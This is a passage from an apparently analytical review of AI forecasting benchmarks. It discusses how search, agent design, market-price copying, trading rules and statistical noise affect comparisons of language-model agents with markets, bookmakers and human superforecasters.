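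The models also chose how much to read. Those that read more may differ in other ways, such as how well they write search terms. A better test would limit the same model to one, five or twenty pages on the same questions.

Extra reading doesn't always help. In *rTaste* (2026), agents studied a research paper, designed an experiment and forecast its result. A model that saw only the paper and a summary of the planned experiments did about as well. The agents' Brier score was better by 0.006, with a 95% interval that included zero.

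### Where agents with search went wrong

Wang and colleagues also compared the models' average Brier score on each question with and without search. Search lowered the average below 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast, on 41 questions and raised it above 0.25 on 11. On 76 questions, about a quarter of the test, the average was worse than 0.25 both with and without search.

The agents didn't necessarily show bad judgment on those 76 questions. Any forecast on the wrong side of 50% scores worse than 0.25, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every event a 70% chance would do worse than a constant 50% forecast on 30% of them. To find actual mistakes, the researchers read the agents' research on eight of the questions and found three kinds of mistake.

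One error is trusting a specific but unofficial report over a newer official statement. One question asked whether India's space agency would launch Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight, by September 15. With only the archive, every model gave a launch at most a 40% chance. With web search, four models raised their estimates to between 50% and 75%. Two of them cited a launch window that had circulated on social media, although the head of the program had more recently said the launch would come at the end of the year or later. The launch did not happen by the deadline.

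Agents also followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong. The models gave probabilities of 72% to 99% that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. Industry forecasts were well above that figure, but the film took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast.

The third mistake is applying correct evidence to the wrong case. One question asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by September 15. The agents found that a gold coin would take months to produce and assumed the same was true of every Trump coin. They missed a $1 coin that the Mint released much faster. *ForeSci* (2026), a test of forecasts about AI research, describes a broader version of this problem, in which an agent's decision does not match its evidence.

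These three examples show how searches can go wrong but not how often. None of them is about finance, but finance accounted for seven of the 11 questions on which search made the forecasts worse.

### The same evidence for every model

When agents do their own searches, a tester can't easily tell whether a poor forecast came from a poor search or from poor use of the results. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live test that removes differences in search between models. A single agent based on GPT-4o searches the web, and every model receives the same news sources and current Kalshi prices. The models then differ only in what they already know and how they use the material.

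On 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, Grok 4 0.189, Claude Sonnet 4 0.194, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.197 and Llama 4 Scout 0.219. These five models had identical evidence, but the best and worst scores still differed by 0.035, about as much as search improved GPT-6 Astra's score in FABENCH. This comparison is rough because the two tests use different questions. The gap might have been larger without the market prices, which a weak model can copy.

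Yang and colleagues left out forecasts made within three hours of an event's resolution, because access to breaking news matters more than reasoning at that point. Their results are mostly about sports, which made up 76% of the events.

Yang and colleagues tested stored knowledge by asking the models about 100 past Kalshi events from before their training cutoffs. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognize events in every category, but almost all their answers about weather and politics were wrong. False memories like these could give a forecaster the wrong base rate, but the study did not measure how much they affect forecasts.

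### What the agent's design adds

Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, has a language model keep a short written summary of its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The model updates the summary after each search or calculation, for up to ten steps. The system makes five separate attempts at each question and averages the forecasts.

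Murphy removed or replaced one part of the system at a time and tested each version on 400 past ForecastBench questions. The full system had a Brier Index of 69.4 without market prices or any final adjustment for calibration. The table shows how each change affected the index, and "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Change | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
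|---|---|---|---|
| No search, tools or steps | −9.2 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| No web search | −8.4 | −0.7 (n.s.) | −4.6 |
| All searches at once, then one answer | +1.7 (n.s.) | −9.2 | −3.8 |
| No written summary | −2.5 | −3.6 | −3.0 |
| Kimi instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.9 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro | −3.8 | −0.8 (n.s.) | −2.3 |
| No tools for fetching data | +2.0 | −2.8 | −0.4 (n.s.) |

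Web search mattered most overall, but nearly all of its benefit came on market questions, which tend to depend on the news. On questions about data series, the agent needed the tools that fetch the data. A benchmark's mix of questions therefore partly determines which ability appears to improve the score.

Removing the written summary worsened the score as much as switching to a weaker model, which is good evidence that design can matter as much as the choice of model. The effect of searching all at once is harder to interpret, because on dataset questions that version did much worse than a model with no search or tools. Something about the version itself may have been at fault. The losses also can't be added up to find each part's share of the score, because the parts depend on one another. Murphy used mainly one model and only past questions, and cautions that the results may not carry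 over to other models or to live forecasting.

Averaging five attempts raised the index by about 1.2 points compared with a single attempt. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses a method that helps explain such gains by splitting forecasting error into bias, lack of information and noise. Averaging mainly reduces noise, the random variation between attempts, so a developer can improve a score this way without improving the agent's research.

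FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that agents with more consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate, and that consistency can be used to rank agents before any question resolves. An agent can still be consistently wrong. FutureSearch's own system beat Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest single-model agent in one of its comparisons, by 0.010. FutureSearch doesn't publish how the system works, so outsiders can't tell which part of the design produced the lead.

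A more elaborate design can also make forecasts worse. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, compared several methods on 16 sets of ForecastBench questions from 2025. The simplest method based its forecasts on how often a data series had risen over the same length of time in the past. Its average Brier score of 0.1841 was better than the 0.2054 for an imitation of a system in which five specialized agents forecast and a supervisor combines their answers. A program that chose a method for each question, based on factors such as the amount of past data and the kind of market price available, scored 0.1839, an improvement over the simplest method too small to be meaningful.

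The best method depended on where the question came from. In one question set, the historical method scored 0.111 on questions about political violence and the simulated multi-agent system scored 0.154, where lower is better. On Polymarket questions, the multi-agent system did better, with 0.017 against 0.021, because it used the market price. Wang used fixed formulas in place of language models and did not search the live web. The study is therefore better evidence about when to trust past data or an outside estimate than about how much a language model's reasoning improves forecasts.

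### From a good score to good reasoning

*Martingale Score* (2025), a paper on how language models revise their beliefs, calls accurate forecasting a "strong proxy for rational reasoning under uncertainty." It argues that a forecaster can be accurate over many questions only by looking for evidence and revising its beliefs by the right amount. This is plausible for a long record of forecasts, but much less so for a single one.

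Murphy reproduces one agent's attempt at a question about whether WorldAtlas, a geography website, would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. After its first search, the agent gave a probability of 5%, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It then found that President Trump had ordered the change and that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised its forecast to 65%. It later learned that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which take longer to update, and ended at 28%. The answer was No, so the final forecast had a Brier score of 0.078. The first forecast would have scored better, at 0.0025, even though the agent made it before learning the most important fact, Trump's order.

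The *Moana* forecasts may be the reverse case. If every published estimate is well above a threshold, a high probability is reasonable, and the film's poor opening doesn't prove otherwise. A 99% forecast was probably too confident, but one failure can't show whether an 80% forecast was too.

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) try to score the reasoning separately in *WORLDREASONER*. Their backtest has 345 questions and a saved collection of dated articles. An agent gives its answer, a probability and its sources, and in some conditions also draws a graph of the events it predicts will cause the outcome. After the question resolves, other language-model agents build a reference graph of what led to the outcome. The benchmark then checks how many of the agent's sources appear in the reference material and how many of the five most important events appear in the agent's graph.

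Six models answered a subset of 120 questions. On questions that opened after each model's training cutoff, they were right 58.7% of the time without search and 68.8% with it. When they also had to draw a graph, accuracy fell to 64.4%. The graphs contained only 9.8% of the most important events, though some of those events had probably not happened by the forecast date.

When the agents only searched, 63.7% of the sources behind correct answers matched the reference material, compared with 61.5% for incorrect answers. When they also drew graphs, the figures were 62.6% and 48.0%. A correct answer was therefore better evidence of well-chosen sources when the agents also drew graphs.

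This test has its own weaknesses. People checked 492 events in the reference graphs and accepted 68% of them. They rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event. The agents that build the graphs also have access to the outcome, so the graphs may contain too much of the evidence that pointed toward it. If so, a sensible argument for an outcome that didn't happen would get a low score, and part of the score gap between right and wrong answers would come from the method.

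A model can also answer correctly without reasoning about the future. GPT-5.4 without search was right on 69.2% of the 120 questions but only 52.7% of those that opened after its training cutoff, which implies about 83% on the earlier questions. Some of those may have been easier, but Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to memory.

Yang and colleagues had a language model grade the written explanations in Prophet Arena from 1 to 5. GPT-5 had the best average grade, 3.88, and the best Brier score, and Llama 4 Scout was last on both. The two rankings differed in between, with Gemini 2.5 Flash second on grade but fourth on Brier score. People who graded 170 of the same explanations differed from the grading model by less than half a point on average. That is reasonable agreement, but the average grades of the three models in the middle were only 0.16 points apart, so the grades can't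 reliably rank them.

The largest study of this question uses human forecasters. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 55,463 forecasts with written reasons from the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. GPT-4o checked each explanation for 60 features, such as the use of past data or signs of extreme confidence, and a statistical model combined these into one quality score. The score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, but at 0.51 with a forecaster's average accuracy over a season, which depends less on chance.

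Readers are easily misled by the length of an explanation, which had a correlation of 0.62 with people's ratings of its quality but almost none with the accuracy of the forecast. The automated score was also better at spotting poor forecasts than excellent ones. Accuracy rose sharply from the lowest-scoring explanations to those about a third of the way up the scale, then changed little. If the same is true of AI agents, reading their explanations could help a tester reject careless forecasts, but the tester would still need a long record of resolved questions to choose between two good agents.

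## Whether an agent adds anything to a market price

Many benchmark questions come from prediction markets, and an agent that reads the price can repeat it and score about as well as the traders. Paleka and colleagues call this "piggybacking on human forecasts" and point out that it can make it circular to claim that an agent matches human accuracy. People on forecasting sites can also see the crowd's forecast, but they have a reason to try to beat it, while an agent can get a respectable benchmark score just by copying it.

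Dominus mentions a July 2026 test by the Financial Times in which an AI system predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions as well as the market did. By its own account, the system had relied on trackers of market expectations, so the tie is weak evidence that it understood the Federal Reserve.

### Matching, improving and profiting

An agent matches a price if its forecasts score about as well as the price does. It improves on the price if its forecasts score better, or if combining the two gives a better forecast than the price alone. It profits if its trades earn more than they cost. Reports of AI forecasting often conflate these claims, but an agent can score better than the price without profiting, or the reverse.

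A little algebra shows how they are related. Write f for the agent's forecast, m for the market price and o for the outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose the agent buys f − m contracts, or bets on No when that number is negative. Each contract costs m and pays o, so the profit is (f − m)(o − m), and

2(f − m)(o − m) = [(m − o)² − (f − o)²] + (f − m)²

The bracketed part is the agent's improvement on the price's Brier score. The last term is the agent's squared disagreement with the price. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, prove a version of this result for any proper scoring rule.

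Because the last term is never negative, an agent with a better Brier score than the price makes money from bets of this size, before trading costs. An agent with a worse score can make money too. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the price is 0.5, the forecast is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.6. The forecast's expected Brier score is 0.33, which is worse than the price's 0.25. But the agent still earns an average of 10 cents per contract, because it pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60.

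The average of the same product, (f − m)(o − m), shows whether the agent's forecasts contain information missing from the price. If the average is positive, moving the price slightly toward the agent's forecast improves the price's Brier score, though the agent's own forecasts may still score worse than the price.

An accurate agent can still lose money by choosing the wrong bet sizes. Suppose eleven contracts cost 50 cents each, and each pays $1 if a particular event happens. The agent gives ten of the events a probability of 0.55 when the true probability is 0.45, and correctly gives the other 0.90. Its forecasts are better than the prices overall, because the price of the last contract is so far off. If the agent buys one contract of each, it expects to lose 5 cents on each of the ten and gain 40 on the other, for a net loss of 10 cents. If it instead sizes its bets in proportion to its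 disagreement with the price, buying 0.05 of a contract on each of the ten and 0.40 on the other, it expects to gain 13.5 cents.

### The price in ForecastBench's prompts

In an August 2026 forum post, Dominus calculated the score an entrant on ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard would get by submitting the ten-day-old market price in its prompt unchanged.

Because the leaderboard measures forecasts against the market price on the deadline, a copy of that price gets an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. The price in the prompt is older and slightly worse. On 3,175 questions where both were known, it had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the deadline price. Adding the difference to the average difficulty gives

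100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than this, so about three-quarters would have done at least as well by copying the number in the prompt. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points above this baseline, and Cassi, the AI system with the best result, scored 5.67 points above it.

Dominus also tested whether each entry's difference from the market could be luck. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the price and none scored significantly better, after a correction for multiple tests. The correction is needed because some entries will look good by chance. Before the correction, two entries, Cassi and the superforecasters, scored significantly better than the market. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if none of them had a real advantage, about two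 would still score significantly better by luck.

This result is slightly weaker evidence against the entrants than it sounds. Dominus says they were compared with the price they were shown, but adjusted scores measure the distance from the deadline price. An entrant who copied the price from the prompt would do worse than the deadline price by 0.0076 on average, and with enough questions could be one of the 442. The deadline price is a fair standard for entrants with search tools, because they could have looked it up. But the test doesn't establish that nobody improved on the older price, and it could easily miss a small edge.

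Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because others had named both before the analysis. Their uncorrected p-values are 0.004 and 0.017. The argument is sound for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human comparison since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, because the organizers had singled it out in their July 2026 report on parity for its high score on market questions, and Dominus's test used many of the same results.

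The organizers' baseline models answer identical questions with and without the market price, which provides the clearest evidence of how much the price helps. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The price helped in 29 of 30 runs. But 68.1 is below the 70.93 scored by the price alone, so when these models departed from the price, they made the forecast worse on average.

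None of this proves that any particular entrant copied the market price. For one anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. Its developers may have used the price given in the prompt or fetched a newer one, or their agent may have read the same news as the traders and reached the same conclusion. Many of the questions were nearly settled, and on those any sensible forecast would be close to the market price. Dominus makes no claim about how the entrants produced their forecasts.

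The organizers had already disclosed the basic problem. As Dominus acknowledges, they had reported that the best models in their original study all had the crowd's forecast, and that the best model without it was less accurate. They had also published the difficulty adjustment, their reasons for it, and a separate leaderboard without the prices. Dominus's complaint is mainly about how other people quote the scores.

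### Forecasting without seeing the price

Hiding the market price from an agent removes the easiest way to copy it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents research a question separately, a supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a formula then pushes the combined forecast away from 50%. The researchers blocked the main prediction-market sites and tested the system on 76 of ForecastBench's market questions, with and without the price in the prompt.

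| Information available | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither price nor search | 0.116 |
| Price, no search | 0.103 |
| Search, no price | 0.085 |
| Price and search | 0.075 |
| *The price by itself* | 0.096 |

When the model was given the price but couldn't search, it forecast less accurately than the price, as did ForecastBench's baseline models. The best system in the original ForecastBench study scored 0.109 on these questions with the price in its prompt, and would have done better by repeating the price. Bridgewater's system with search forecast more accurately than the price without seeing it.

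The result was different on busier markets. Alur and colleagues collected 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded, and had the system forecast each one as of five dates. Its Brier score was 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market. But a blend that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone. The system's forecasts seem to have contained information that the market prices lacked, even though they were less accurate overall.

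That conclusion depends on the backtest being free of later information. The researchers estimate that about 1.65% of the search results contained some. Removing the forecasts that a language model had flagged as suspect barely changed the score on ForecastBench, but a manual check found that the same model had missed 9 of 25 leaks. Even a little leakage gives an agent information that traders lacked at the time, and such information improves a blend of the agent's forecast and the market price. A live test in August 2025 avoided the problem, and the system scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111. With only 64 resolved markets, the difference could easily be luck.

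An agent's chances against a market also depend on when it makes the forecast. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models forecast 150 markets on the exchange Kalshi at five points between opening and closing, without showing them the price. They report a skill score:

1 − (agent's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A positive skill score means the agent beat the market. Just after opening, four of the ten models with search beat it, led by Claude Opus 4.5 at +0.167. Just before closing, all ten scored far below it, with Claude at −0.829. Across all five time points, no model beat the market. The skill score divides the gap between agent and market by the market's own Brier score, which is close to zero just before closing, so the late losses look larger than they are. If the market's Brier score is 0.02, an agent that is 0.017 worse has a skill score of −0.85, but if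 the market's score is 0.20, the same gap gives −0.085.

The models also did best where traders were least sure. On markets priced between 40% and 60%, seven of the ten beat the price. When Claude disagreed with a price in that range by more than 20 points, its side won 81% of the time, compared with 20% when it disagreed that much with a price within 10 points of 0% or 100%.

These are point estimates from subsets of 150 markets. The natural explanation is that few people have traded in a new market, so an agent can find public news that the price doesn't yet reflect. But leakage could produce a similar pattern, because it would help most in a market's early, uncertain stages. The agents used date-filtered web search, which often lets later information through. All the markets resolved after the models' stated cutoffs, but some had been open for up to 337 days, so a model's training data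 may include news from after the market opened.

Prophet Arena provides some evidence that an agent can add to a market price, and leakage can't explain it because the test is live. Yang and colleagues found that several models beat Kalshi's prices when the event was far off, while the market was most accurate near the end. Those models were given the current price, so copying it would only have matched the market.

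### Agents against bookmakers

Bookmakers' odds for major soccer matches are harder to beat than the price in a new prediction market. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) compared four agents with those odds on all 104 matches. About 24 hours before each match, the agents gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could stake up to $100 of imaginary money. The researchers removed the bookmaker's margin from the odds and converted them to probabilities. The Brier scores add the squared errors on all three outcomes, so they run from 0 to 2. Lower is better for both scores in the table.

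| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic loss | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker's odds | 0.4688 | 0.807 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | −18.1% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.803 | +10.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 0.814 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | +3.7% |

The odds had the best Brier score, but Grok and Claude were narrowly ahead on logarithmic loss. With 104 matches, these results are a tie. Most of the odds were opening odds from a single bookmaker, so an agent could have found newer odds.

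All four agents' probabilities correlated with the odds at 0.97 to 0.99. Claude cited the odds in every forecast, while Gemini cited them in 12%. Gemini may have read the odds without saying so, or reached similar numbers from team news and recent results.

Claude had the best Brier score of the four agents and the worst return. It placed 58% of its bets against the bookmaker's favorite and lost 24% of the money it staked on them. Ding and colleagues write that betting against the market was unprofitable for every agent, but their table shows that Grok made money on its five bets of this kind.

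The agents' profits are poor evidence of skill. Favorites won more often than the odds implied, so betting $100 on the favorite in every match, which requires no information beyond the odds, would have made $1,041. That is a 10% return and more than any agent made.

In the other World Cup test, six models' picks were about as accurate as always choosing the favorite. Wang and colleagues also gave the models a handicap, a number of goals added to or subtracted from one team's score, and asked which side would win after the adjustment. A handicap is meant to make the two sides about equally likely to win, so knowing the favorite helps very little. The models were right 54.5% of the time on average, compared with 53.8% for always backing the favorite. The best model, Claude, reached 58.7%. Someone guessing at random would do that well in roughly one tournament in 20, and the chance that at least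 one of six guessers would do so is higher.

### Trading profit as a measure

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, argue that profit is a harder and more meaningful test than accuracy, because a trader makes money only where the market is wrong. A winning contract bought at 99 cents is almost no evidence of skill. Wins at 20 cents suggest an edge over the market, but only after many such trades, since a fairly priced 20-cent contract pays out a fifth of the time.

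Six leading models each received $10,000 in real money. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model could search the web, read its notes and trade. From January 12 to March 9, 2026, each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi. On Polymarket, where the models traded for only the last month of that period and could choose any market on the site, the average loss was 1.1%. The amount of research a model did was not correlated with its results.

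Losses like these show that the models traded badly, but not how good their forecasts were, because the models also chose their own bet sizes and paid the spread between buying and selling prices. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated forecasting from trading by applying five trading rules to one set of archived forecasts from the paper's own Polymarket agent. Betting $10 on each of 58 trades returned −10.7%. Staking the same total in proportion to the agent's disagreement with the price returned −55.5%. The full system, which dropped 16 of the trades and varied its stakes, returned +15.9%. Equal stakes on the remaining 42 trades lost 4.7%.

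The forecasts behind all these returns had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always answering 50%. This may be partly because the agent proposed trades only where it thought the price was wrong, and its own mistakes would be concentrated in those cases. Proportional betting is close to the rule that Gu and colleagues recommend, but their guarantee applies only to a forecaster who scores better than the price. The researchers devised the profitable rule themselves, and 42 trades from their own archive are weak evidence that it works.

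Gu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that some recent models improve on market prices. They compared 94,453 forecasts by 18 models with the Kalshi and Polymarket prices at the time. Three models had significantly better Brier scores than the market: Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.0076, Claude Fable 5 by 0.0039 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.0033. The table splits their simulated returns into the two parts of the formula above, as percentages of the money spent.

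| Model | From accuracy | From disagreement | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |

GPT-5.5 made money although its forecasts scored no better than the price, as the theory allows. Most of the 18 models lost money.

An agent can't score better than the market price by copying it, unless it copies a newer price. In ForecastBench, a price ten days newer scored 0.0076 better, which equals Gemini's whole advantage. Gu and colleagues matched each forecast with a price from the same time, so any such effect should be much smaller in their results. Luck is also unlikely to explain all three results, although the models forecast many of the same events. The returns are less certain because the simulation assumed that bets wouldn't change the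 price, however large they were.

The researchers, one of whom works at Kalshi's research arm, also tried their method with real money. An agent based on Gemini 3 started with $200 and had $360.67 after 26 days, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. Fees came to $26.31, or 13% of the starting money. The trial shows that the method can make a profit after real trading costs, but a month of trading in 129 markets is far too little to establish a lasting edge.

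### Scoring the edge over the crowd

Paleka and colleagues propose that ambitious benchmarks score how much an agent improves on the human crowd's forecasts instead of how accurate it is. The tester could then show every agent the market price, and an agent that copied it would score zero. ForecastBench's adjusted score already works this way on market questions, apart from the ten-day gap between the two prices. Dominus suggests quoting that score and marking on the leaderboard what an agent would score by copying the price, which would take the organizers almost no effort.

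An agent's edge over a market price is hard to measure because good agents and good markets rarely disagree by much. If an event has even odds, the price is off by d, and the agent gives the correct probability, then the agent's average advantage is d² per question, with a standard deviation of about d. It therefore takes about 4/d² independent questions for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error. That is about 400 questions if the price is off by 10 percentage points and 1,600 if it is off by 5.

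The size of the edge also depends on the market. An agent could raise its score by entering tests full of new, thinly traded markets, without forecasting any better. And if traders use the same agents, prices will reflect their forecasts and the measured edge will shrink even as the agents improve. Alur and colleagues similarly argue that widely available AI forecasters may make financial markets harder for everyone to predict.

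Comparing scores alone would also have missed what Bridgewater's system added on the busier markets. Its forecasts scored worse than the market price there, but combining them with the price gave more accurate forecasts than the price alone. A benchmark could measure this contribution by reporting the score of a blend of the agent's forecast and the price, with the weights fixed in advance on other questions.

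The most serious omission in measuring an agent's edge over the market price is how well the agent would forecast questions that have no market. An agent that matched a busy market without seeing its price would get an edge of zero, the same as one that copied the price. But only the first could help a company forecast its own sales or a ministry forecast demand for hospital beds, because those questions have no price to copy. To tell the two agents apart, a benchmark has to run each one both with and without the price, and block market sites when the price is withheld.

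## Comparisons with expert human forecasters

Most questions have no market price to set against an agent's forecast. Testers can instead recruit skilled people and have them answer too.

In a fair comparison, the human forecasters and the agent answer the same questions on the same date, with access to the same public information. If the humans answer on Monday and the agent on Thursday, the agent has three more days of news. The humans also need enough time, because someone who must answer hundreds of questions in a weekend will do worse than they would with three days for each.

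The tester also has to say whether each side is a single forecaster or a group whose forecasts are pooled. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6, and ten people's forecasts scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.15. If their errors are independent, one person's forecast is on average 0.0225 worse than the best possible Brier score, while the average of all ten forecasts is 0.00225 worse. An agent that is 0.01 worse than the best possible score would do better than a typical member of the group but worse than the group's average forecast.

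### The parity finding on ForecastBench

The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters rests mainly on *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The institute compared the leading systems' overall scores with that of the superforecasters' median forecast and calculated a one-sided p-value for each system. Cassi had the highest, 0.41, which means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put Cassi at least as far behind as it was 41% of the time. Two xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. All four are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the institute calls these systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

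Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

Cassi was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these a better test of humanlike skill than dataset questions, because many concern one-off events, while forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which scores new entries after about ten days using only dataset questions.

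The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical link between those predictions and current AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It adds that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The comparison can't be very precise because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. Dominus's p-value of 0.017 for the superforecasters' lead over the market implies that this lead is uncertain by about three index points in either direction, and in August Cassi was only one point ahead of the superforecasters on market questions. Removing this uncertainty would take new human forecasts or the resolution of more questions from 2024, not additional AI forecasts.

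AI developers also get many attempts to beat the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who took part in a survey by the institute: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." If ten systems were each truly worse than the superforecasters by one standard error, and their errors were independent, there would be an 82% chance that at least one would rank above the superforecasters. The real chance is lower because the entries share questions and often models. For the same reason, the 17 entries on the preliminary leaderboard provide much less evidence than 17 independent results would. If the superforecasters were unlucky in 2024, all 17 entries benefit.

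### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies to the parity report. The company sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, businesses and nonprofits, so it has a financial interest in human forecasters remaining more accurate than language models. Most of its objections concern the study's design, and readers can judge those on their merits.

Its main objection is that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024, which the institute concedes. The age of the forecasts doesn't automatically favor the AI systems, because ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty. But checking whether that adjustment still works after two years would require people to answer current questions. People might also forecast better now. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville writes that the best human forecasters now use AI to help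 with both research and analysis.

Good Judgment also objects to the conditions in 2024. The superforecasters had many questions, little time and few chances to update, and they worked largely alone. The company says that about eight of them answered each question on average, compared with at least 16 even in its most basic commissions. Tetlock and colleagues credited teamwork with an improvement of about 10% among the original tournament's volunteers. If it helped superforecasters as much, a Brier score of 0.086 would fall to 0.077, and their index would rise by about 1.5 points, far more than the gap of a tenth of a point that Harford reported between the two sides in October. The true effect might be smaller, because the median of eight forecasts already captures some of the benefit of a team.

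Good Judgment is less persuasive about the questions. It points out that two of the institute's example market questions could be settled from a database: whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. That is true, but two examples don't show how much of the market score comes from such questions. The company also asks whether the leading systems are copying market prices, which can't be determined from their scores alone.

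Its warning about early rankings has better support. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April only one did. Some of July's 17 entries may have dropped in the same way, although the institute says its own analysis found early rankings robust.

Good Judgment prefers the Financial Times' test, which also included superforecasters and covered the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%. The market's probability was in the low 90s, and the AI system's fell below 90% before moving back toward the others. The Federal Reserve cut rates, but a single correct forecast of 100% is poor evidence of judgment, since an overconfident forecaster would have given the same answer. The Federal Reserve has only about eight scheduled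 meetings a year, so a track record builds up slowly.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. It doesn't appear to have published any results from that round by early December, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), dated November 19, still relied on the July report. Good Judgment worries that a repeat of the 2024 design would update the human forecasts but keep the other problems. It would prefer an ongoing contest in which people and AI systems revise their forecasts on questions proposed by decision makers.

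### Metaculus' professionals against teams of bots

In the same reply, Good Judgment wrote that Metaculus' professional forecasters had led AI in every quarterly competition "by a large margin." That claim was out of date by September 2, when Wilson (2026) published the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

Metaculus' comparison is fairer than ForecastBench's in one important respect, because both sides answer the same questions and their forecasts close at the same time. Metaculus combines ten professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and ten bots' forecasts into another, then compares the two. It picks the bots by their results on questions that the professionals didn't answer. Picking the ten bots that did best on the shared questions would partly select for luck.

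The professionals are forecasters with excellent records on the site. They can see one another's forecasts and discuss each question in comments, so they have some of the teamwork that Good Judgment found missing from ForecastBench.

The table shows the bot team's average score per question. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The spring figures come from Metaculus, and the summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The summer interval is calculated from that figure's two-sided p-value of 0.935.

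| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means the professionals typically assigned about 22% more probability to the eventual outcome than the bots did, such as 0.61 instead of 0.50. At −1.25, the difference is about 1%.

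The first four seasons show no steady improvement, and the large change came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The teams also came to disagree less, as the intervals imply that the standard deviation of the gap across questions fell from about 42 points to 18.

In spring, the bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric questions. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from these differences because the samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. Still, a different mix of questions could have changed which team came out ahead.

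### Why a small gap doesn't prove equality

The summer p-value of 0.935 means that if the human and bot teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in 93.5% of such tournaments. It does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equally good, because a noisy test can give a high p-value even when one side is clearly better.

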